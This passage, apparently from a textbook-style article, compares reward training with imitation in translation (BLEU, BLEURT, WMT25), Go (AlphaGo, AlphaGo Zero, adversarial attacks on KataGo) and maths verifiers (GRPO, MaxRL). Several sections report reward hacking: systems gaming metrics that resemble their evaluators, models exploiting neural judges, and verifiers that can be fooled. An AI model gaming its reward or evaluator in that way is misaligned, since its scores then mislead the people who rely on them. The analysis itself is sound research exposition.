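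| Direct loss minimisation | A search that takes the task loss into account | Grows with the multiple of the loss | Grows as the multiple shrinks |
| Learned surrogate | A smooth network that approximates the score | Errors in the approximation | Low |

Letting gradients flow through the whole sentence is not enough by itself to improve translation much. Ranzato and colleagues also tested a network that did this by passing on a weighted blend of its most probable words instead of choosing one, but the loss was still the cross-entropy for each word. Its BLEU score for translation was 17.77, almost the same as the 17.74 from ordinary training.

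### Google's test with human raters

All four methods use the score as given, though it may be a poor measure of translation quality. Wu and colleagues tested this at Google with a much larger model, trained on 36 million English-French sentence pairs. They trained it with cross-entropy until it stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then trained it for another three days to maximise GLEU with a policy gradient, keeping a small cross-entropy term for stability.

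This second stage raised the average BLEU score of a single English–French model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development set but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set.

Part of the English–French gain came from reducing translations that were too short or left out part of the source, which Google could also do without retraining by adjusting the program's search to discourage them. On the development data, the best adjustments raised the imitation-trained model's BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4. After reinforcement learning, they raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2, apparently because the model had already learned to cover the whole sentence. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points without the adjustments but only 0.8 with them.

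Wu and colleagues then combined eight models of each kind and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 examples. A rating of 0 meant complete nonsense and 6 meant a perfect translation. The raters also saw translations from an older phrase-based system, which joins together translations of short phrases, and the human references:

| Source of the translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
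|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural models before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural models after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human rating fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The sample of 500 examples was fairly small.
- The gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice.
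- BLEU may not match translation quality as people judge it.

The table gives a rough way to weigh these explanations. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural models, the human rating rose by about 0.18 for each BLEU point. At that rate, another 0.81 points would have raised it by 0.14. If the difference between the two neural systems' ratings had a standard deviation of 1 across sentences, its average over 500 sentences would have a standard error of 0.045, small enough to detect a gain of 0.14. A smaller gain could still have been missed. The result therefore suggests that a BLEU point gained by training on word overlap raised the human rating less than one gained by building a better kind of system, though comparing the two neural systems cannot prove this on its own.

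Google's researchers considered the doubt serious enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their later experiments on the company's own, much larger datasets.

### Training on a learned metric

BLEU also limits what reward maximisation can achieve, because only a match with the reference earns full marks. A translation that improves on the reference loses points for using different words. One possible remedy is to train on a metric that has learned from human ratings, such as BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with the reference and predicts how people would rate it. Its developers trained it first on artificial examples, then on human ratings from 2017 to 2019.

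Shu and colleagues started with imitation-trained models for four language pairs and trained them further on BLEURT. For each sentence, the model produced ten candidates. BLEURT picked out the best and the worst, and training widened the gap between the model's scores for the two until it reached a set margin. This required less memory than minimum risk training, which needs the model's probabilities for every candidate. The results were:

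| Translation into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

For Japanese, BLEURT rose by 31% while BLEU fell by more than a quarter. When Shu and colleagues trained the same Japanese model on a version of BLEU instead, BLEU rose only to 28.92.

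They then asked crowdworkers to compare translations from Japanese, German and Russian. There were 50 comparisons for each pair of models in each language, and three people judged each one. Most workers were not expected to know the source language, so they judged mainly by the reference. The workers considered adequacy (how well the meaning matched), fluency, and coverage (how much of the content the translation kept).

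For Japanese, the model trained on BLEURT won on adequacy in 26% of comparisons and lost in 29%, with the rest tied. It won 24% and lost 22% on fluency, and won 22% and lost 20% on coverage. Human judges therefore showed no clear preference, even though BLEU had fallen by eight points and the new translations differed from the old ones by an average of 12.3 tokens in sentences of about 26 words. With only 50 comparisons, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline.

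Across the three languages, people preferred the BLEURT-trained models to the originals in 24% of comparisons against 22% on adequacy, and 23% against 17% on coverage, with a tie on fluency. Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that training on BLEURT improves translation, especially coverage. But the lead in coverage is about nine comparisons out of 150, which could be due to chance. Models trained on BLEU had a larger lead over the originals on adequacy, 26% to 16%, yet narrowly lost to the BLEURT-trained models in direct comparisons. These results do not establish which score is better to train on.

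Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than the original model's, 10 to be about as good and 5 to be worse. This suggests that many of the changes were improvements that BLEU did not capture. They also found that BLEURT could give strange scores to translations containing rare words. In one constructed example, two translations differed only in which wrong surname they gave a basketball player, but their BLEURT scores were far apart. A model trained on BLEURT could learn to exploit such score differences, which are unrelated to quality.

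### Metric-tuned systems at WMT

WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a competition that compares automatic scores with human judgements on a much larger scale. In 2025 it evaluated 36 systems from participants and 24 language models and online services that the organisers added. The organisers used an automatic ranking to choose which systems humans would evaluate. They published it in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) and warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them.

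*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation, the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs.

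In most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. The results for Shy-hunyuan-MT varied widely, even among the language pairs where it had ranked first automatically. Human translations also took part in the ranking, and a range means that the differences within it were not statistically clear:

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place according to people | Its human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's human score |
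|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained. Its developers used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output's score with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. The scores came from XCOMET-XXL, a network trained on human ratings, and from GEMBA, a method that prompts a language model to judge translations. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET, along with GEMBA using different language models as judges. The system had therefore been trained on metrics closely related to those used to rank it. Other systems also fell in the human ranking, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to choose among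 candidate translations.

For Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics scoring a translation without a reference typically receive no label for the target language, so they would probably fail to detect this error. Training a system on such a metric would therefore not penalise the mistake.

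The competition did not test the same system with and without metric training, so its results don't show how much that training helped or hurt. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the systems that followed the competition's restrictions, winning that category in 10 language pairs. For English–Korean, human evaluators placed it in the top group with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation. Training on metrics may well have improved its translations but raised its automatic scores much more. This kind of gap between scores and quality was measured more directly in experiments on summaries, where researchers could vary how hard they optimised a learned score.

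The competition also showed the limits of using human translations as the standard. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat them in 10. A metric that gives full marks only for matching the reference would penalise a system for improving on the human translator. Metrics that work without a reference can reward those improvements, but they lose the reference as a check on whether the translation is right.

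Developers have since become more cautious about the older learned metrics. Cohere's technical report *North Small Translate* (2026) says that XCOMET and MetricX, another learned metric, no longer correlate well with human evaluation. The company instead asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to judge adequacy and fluency separately. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition entry that chooses among candidate translations by comparing them with one another in a round-robin vote. It reports that this method agrees with human judgements much better than the usual metric-based methods.

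Language models used as judges can become training targets too. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues included GEMBA, one such judge, in the automatic ranking, partly to reduce the ranking's bias towards systems that use metrics to choose their translations, but some participants had already used GEMBA directly as a reward.

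## Go programs trained on human moves and on winning

In Go, unlike in translation, the reward can be the true objective. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can apply the rules to the final position and award +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Large collections of games between strong players also exist, so researchers could train a network to copy their moves, train it to win, and compare the results.

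### AlphaGo's two stages

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training AlphaGo's policy in two stages.

In the first stage, a 13-layer network learned to imitate human players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and the network's top choice matched the human move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen. The best result from other research groups was 44.4%.

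Small gains in accuracy usually made the network much stronger, but a more accurate version could still be weaker. The version that AlphaGo used in matches was 55.4% accurate. Another version, which received less information about each position but averaged its predictions over rotations and reflections of the board, reached 55.7%. It won only 32% of its games against the match version when both played without looking ahead. Accuracy counts every missed move equally, even though some mistakes do far more damage in a game than others.

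In the second stage, the network started from the weights it had learned by imitation and trained to win, using the policy gradient from the translation case. It played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat only its latest version. Every move it made in a game received the same score, +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost.

AlphaGo's second stage of training credited every move in a game with the game's result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Good moves in lost games therefore got negative credit and bad moves in won games got positive credit, so a move's quality showed only in its average credit over many games. A move that leads to a win 52% of the time has an average credit of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, and it takes about 625 games for the standard error of that average to fall to 0.04. The second stage used 1.28 million games, which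 took one day on 50 graphics processors. Subtracting a prediction of the result from the credit, as a baseline, improved performance slightly.

The reward-trained network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It won 85% of its games, without looking ahead, against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which simulated 100,000 continuations for each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

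### Why the imitation network worked better in the search

In matches, AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations one at a time. It also had a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. Each simulation had three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly followed the move with the highest Q + u. Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus for moves that the search has tried less often.
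2. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a quick game played out to the end.
3. It used this estimate to update Q for every move along the path.

After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often. The policy network affected the search through the bonus,

u = k P √(ΣN) / (1 + N),

where P is the probability the policy gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves in that position, and k is a constant.

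Silver and colleagues found that the search played better when P came from the imitation network than from the reward-trained one. They suggest this was because people choose a "diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move.

A small example shows why that could matter. Suppose k = 5, as in AlphaGo, and a position has two moves. Move A has an average result of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1, while B is untried and starts at 0. The search first tries B after 22 simulations if the policy gives B a probability of 5%, but after about 3,300 if the policy gives it 0.1%. A policy that is almost always right to prefer A will win more games on its own, but it makes the search slower to find the positions where B is better.

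The explanation is plausible, though Silver and colleagues offer it only as a presumption. The reward in the second stage was correct, but it measured how well the network played alone, whereas the search used the network to decide which moves to examine.

The second stage still contributed to the final program. A value network trained on the reward-trained policy's games worked better in the search than one trained on the imitation policy's games. Self-play also supplied enough separate games to prevent memorisation. When the value network trained on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. When it trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the error was 0.226 on those positions and 0.234 on new ones.

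AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

The next program used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and played random moves. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result, between −1 and +1. Training repeated these steps:

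1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The program records how often the search explored each move, as a share of the total. These shares are the search probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves it picks moves at random in proportion to π, which makes the games more varied, and after that it picks the most explored move.
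3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. The network trains on positions sampled from the latest 500,000 games.
5. After every 1,000 training updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

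For each position, the loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term trains the prediction of the winner. The second, summed over the moves a, is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities and the network's move probabilities. The third is a small penalty on large values of the weights θ, to prevent overfitting.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but the search explores A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The search probabilities are then 25% and 75%, and the cross-entropy is −0.25 log 0.6 − 0.75 log 0.4 = 0.81. Training raises the network's probability for B towards 75%, and the cross-entropy would reach its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. If the network predicted a result of 0.2 and the player won, the first term adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the loss.

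The cross-entropy term is the ordinary imitation loss, with the search as the demonstrator, so AlphaGo Zero learned its moves by copying, without a policy gradient. The imitation ceiling still applies in each round, since an exact copy of the search's choices would play only as well as the search. But the network guides the search, so a better network makes the search stronger, which gives the next round a better demonstrator.

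This works only if the search plays better than the network that guides it. The final AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search. On the same kind of scale as chess ratings, the network was rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 with search. The search can improve on the network because it looks at what happens after each move and can use the rules to determine the exact result if a continuation reaches the end of the game.

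The reward affects the moves indirectly. Game results train the value estimate v, which the search uses to evaluate positions. These evaluations affect the move probabilities that the search produces and the network is trained to match. As in DAgger, the demonstrator labels positions from the learner's own games, but here the demonstrator is the search, which also chooses the moves played in those games.

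### The comparison with human data

In a first run of three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the original match.

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on human games from KGS. It predicted 60.4% of human moves correctly, a record at the time, and was better than the self-taught network at predicting both human moves and the winners of professional games. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

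The comparison held the architecture fixed, but not the amount of data or computing power. The KGS collection described in the first AlphaGo paper contained 160,000 games. If AlphaGo Zero played at an even pace, it completed about 1.6 million games in its first 24 hours, and it ran 1,600 simulations for each move. The result therefore shows what self-play could achieve when it could generate as much data as it needed, but not that a program learns more from a self-play game than from a human one.

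A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. The final ratings were:

| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Imitation, then policy gradient | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Imitation, then policy gradient | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Imitation, then the same training method as Zero | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |

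AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero. The two programs used the same search and learning algorithm, and Master had a head start from training on human games. The result fits a warning in the AlphaGo Zero paper that expert data may "impose a ceiling" on systems that copy it. But Master also used hand-designed input features and a hand-designed method of playing out games, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data.

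AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Ladders, a type of capture that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

Three features of Go made this possible. First, the reward is exact, although the designers had to choose rules that a program could apply. Human players usually stop early and agree on which stones are dead, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which can score any final position without such an agreement. Second, the simulator is perfect. The rules determine the position after every move, so the search could examine continuations with no risk that its model of the game was wrong. Third, the simulator is fast enough to play millions of complete games. Translation has no exact score,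 and a car on a real road cannot try 1,600 continuations before each steering adjustment.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Even with an exact reward, these programs did not play well in every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

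Researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running KataGo's network, but not access to its weights. Because a beginner would lose every game to a strong KataGo, the adversary first faced early versions, then later ones, and then the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

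The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under Tromp–Taylor scoring. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program.

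Repeating the training against the modified KataGo revealed a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The attack still won 82% of 50 games against a million simulations per move and 72% of 50 games against ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

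The adversary was a weak Go player that amateurs could beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its method by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

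KataGo is much harder to beat with ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The handicap was worth about 18 points, and Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo can reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If each variation is one simulation, that is about six times as much search as the 2022 version used when it lost almost every game to the adversary.

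### Why self-play left the weakness

KataGo's mistake differs from reward hacking because KataGo loses under its own reward as well as under the true objective. The reward is correct for every game, but training averages it over games KataGo plays against itself. Suppose a certain kind of ring appears in one self-play game in 100,000. Even if KataGo misjudged it every time, it would lose at most 0.001% of those games as a result, so training would do little to correct the mistake. An opponent who can produce the ring in every game can use the same mistake to win every time.

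The kart driver had a similar problem at the edge of the track, where the human had never driven. Self-play covers many more situations than one driver's laps, because the network trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. But both players tend to play the same way, so the positions in which that way of playing fails may never come up.

Idealised forms of self-play can reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical self-play may not, especially when strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Go results form such a circle, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

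### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the improved networks, the adversary used a slightly different cyclic attack to win 47% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

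*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails on large groups.

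In each case, Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary against the finished program. The results below include a figure for the December 2023 network from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI:

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
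| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries were trained differently, so the higher figure for May 2024 does not mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. The defences did make attacks require more computation, and often made them less reliable. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

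Each defence generalised poorly. After nine rounds, the final program could beat all earlier adversaries, but it still lost to new ones that changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find all versions about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. In their "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from capturing back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

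The vision transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since it pits the program against only one kind of opponent, but they do not rule out a broader weakness of deep learning. Training an otherwise identical program without self-play would have tested this more directly, but they did not do so. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

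One suggested defence is to train against a larger and more varied collection of attacks, or against a population of opponents with different strategies. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

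## Mathematics problems with answers that can be checked

A mathematics problem with a known answer can provide a reward almost as exact as the result of a Go game. If the answer is 204, a short program can read the final number in a language model's solution and compare it with 204. This program is called a verifier, and training on its results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to each problem, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely.

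The method needs an answer key but no worked solutions. It relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider this gap the best-supported explanation of what reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning. The reward is still a proxy, because the verifier checks only the final answer and not the reasoning. A solution that reaches the correct answer of 204 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. Verifiers that a model can fool outright are a bigger problem for coding agents than for mathematics.

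### How GRPO learns from a group of solutions

A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the developers of the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT also used. For each problem, the model samples a group of G solutions, which earn rewards r₁, …, r_G. Each solution then gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

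The baseline is the group's mean reward. Suppose a right solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

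As in REINFORCE, the advantage multiplies the gradient of the solution's log probability. Writing solutions is slow, however, so developers usually make several updates from one large batch, and the policy changes while it is still learning from older samples. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio ρᵢ between the probability that the current policy gives a solution and the probability it had when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of

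min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a correct solution stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more probable, and an incorrect one once it has become 20% less probable. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the policy π for moving away from a reference model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, whose solutions smaller models later copied. The company started from a base model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped the usual imitation stage because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

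In each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A solution earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping its reasoning inside the required tags. For programming questions, test cases checked the answers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge reasoning because it had seen models exploit such judges in long training runs. This run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million solutions.

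During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the older figure of 71.0%.) Voting among several sampled answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, much as voting helped the chess models. R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for length or checking.

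The reward did not measure readability either, and R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one solution. To build the more readable R1, DeepSeek went back to imitation, beginning with several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. An intermediate version trained on these examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% against 46.6% on one test, but its AIME score was only 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and the later stages raised it to 79.8%.

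R1-Zero's reward training used no worked examples, but its base model had already been trained on many. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this earlier training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select from. The improvement from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore shows what a verifier can add to a model already trained on human mathematics. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random weights.

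### Expected reward as the first term of a series

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning puts too little effort into problems the model rarely solves.

Let p be the pass rate on a problem, the probability that one sampled solution is right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is also p, so REINFORCE maximises the average pass rate. Cross-entropy training, if it were possible here, would maximise the average of log p, the log-likelihood of success. The two objectives weight the same increase in p differently. Raising p from 50% to 51% or from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, but the first change raises log p by 0.02 and the second raises it by 0.69.

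A standard series connects the two objectives:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The power (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent solutions are all wrong, which equals 1 − pass@k, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k is right. The first term of the series is p − 1, which is the expected reward minus a constant, so maximising expected reward is the same as maximising that term alone. In magnitude, the term accounts for 0.50 of a total of 0.69 at p = 0.5, but only 0.99 of 4.61 at p = 0.01.

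Taking the gradient of every term gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. The first T terms therefore add up to ∇p multiplied by a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p. With one term the weight is 1, and with infinitely many it is 1/p. GRPO's division by the standard deviation leads to a different weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares them:

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | First 16 terms | Full log-likelihood |
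|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives extra weight to hard problems, but it gives just as much to problems the model almost always solves. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, also find that the way a method scales its rewards determines what it maximises. They show that GRPO approximately maximises arcsin √p, whose slope is half the GRPO weight above.

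### Imitating one's own correct solutions

Tajwar and colleagues' first theorem shows that a model can maximise the likelihood of success by imitating itself. Let m(z) be the probability that the model writes solution z. The pass rate p is the sum of m(z) over all correct solutions. Since ∇m = m ∇log m, as in the derivation of the policy gradient,

∇log p = ∇p / p = Σ (m(z)/p) ∇log m(z), summed over the correct solutions.

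The factor m(z)/p is the probability of z among correct solutions. The gradient of log p is therefore the average of ∇log m(z) over the model's correct solutions, which is the gradient that cross-entropy training would use to imitate them. The model can therefore be trained by sampling solutions from it, discarding the wrong ones and training it to imitate the rest.

When a model is trained only on those of its own solutions that a verifier marks correct, all the new information comes from the verifier. Training on all its solutions would only reproduce the policy it already has. Removing the wrong ones raises the limit on what the model can learn by imitation, as it did when DeepSeek filtered the examples used to train R1's student models, but here the model needs no outside demonstrator.

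The number of solutions that each problem contributes also matters. If a model samples 100 solutions to each of two problems, with pass rates of 50% and 1%, it will typically have 50 correct solutions to the easy problem and one to the hard problem. Imitating all 51 equally follows the gradient of expected reward and gives the easy problem 50 times the total weight of the hard one. Giving each problem the same total weight follows the gradient of log-likelihood. Rejection sampling can do this by sampling until every problem has the same number of correct solutions, but this needs many samples for hard problems.

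Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, samples a fixed number N for every problem and changes the weights. Let K be the number of correct solutions, and let Sᵢ be the gradient of the log probability of solution i. The two estimates are:

- REINFORCE: (1/N) Σ rᵢSᵢ
- MaxRL: (1/K) Σ rᵢSᵢ, or zero if K = 0

The probability that at least one solution is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When that happens, the expected value of the average over the correct ones is ∇p/p, by the theorem above. Multiplying the two gives exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. Sampling more solutions therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to log-likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

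In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's mean reward as a baseline and then divides by that mean, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This changes one line of code. If one solution in 16 is correct, MaxRL gives it an advantage of 15 and each wrong one −1, compared with 3.87 and −0.26 under GRPO. If eight are correct, both methods give +1 and −1. (With the baseline, the method matches the first N − 1 terms instead of N, because it skips groups in which every solution is wrong.)

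The theorem holds for a step taken on fresh samples, but many developers filter a set of solutions once and train on it for a long time. Qin and Springenberg (2025) analyse this practice in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. According to Jiang and colleagues, the paper shows that imitating filtered data maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and that weighting the examples can tighten the bound.

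Such a bound can come from the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x. Let μ be the policy that wrote the solutions, π the policy in training, and r the reward for a solution. The expected reward of π is the average of r × π/μ over the solutions μ wrote. Replacing π/μ with 1 + log(π/μ) never raises this average, so the result is a lower bound. Training can change only its r log π term, which is the usual imitation objective for correct solutions. The bound is exact when π equals μ and becomes less accurate as π moves away from μ. For a correct solution that has become four times as probable, the bound replaces the true ratio of 4 with 2.39.

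That fits the observation in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) that a model trained without negative examples tends to stay close to the policy that produced its data and soon has to sample again to make progress. It may also help explain why, according to *Agent Q* (2024), imitating filtered solutions tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

### MaxRL against GRPO

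Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on classifying ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Cross-entropy can also be used for this task, which let them compare MaxRL with the objective it approximates. An untrained classifier is right about 0.1% of the time, so log-likelihood initially gives each image about 1,000 times the weight that expected reward does. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with 1,024 sampled labels per image. MaxRL learned from the same kind of reward, and with enough samples its results closely followed those of cross-entropy.

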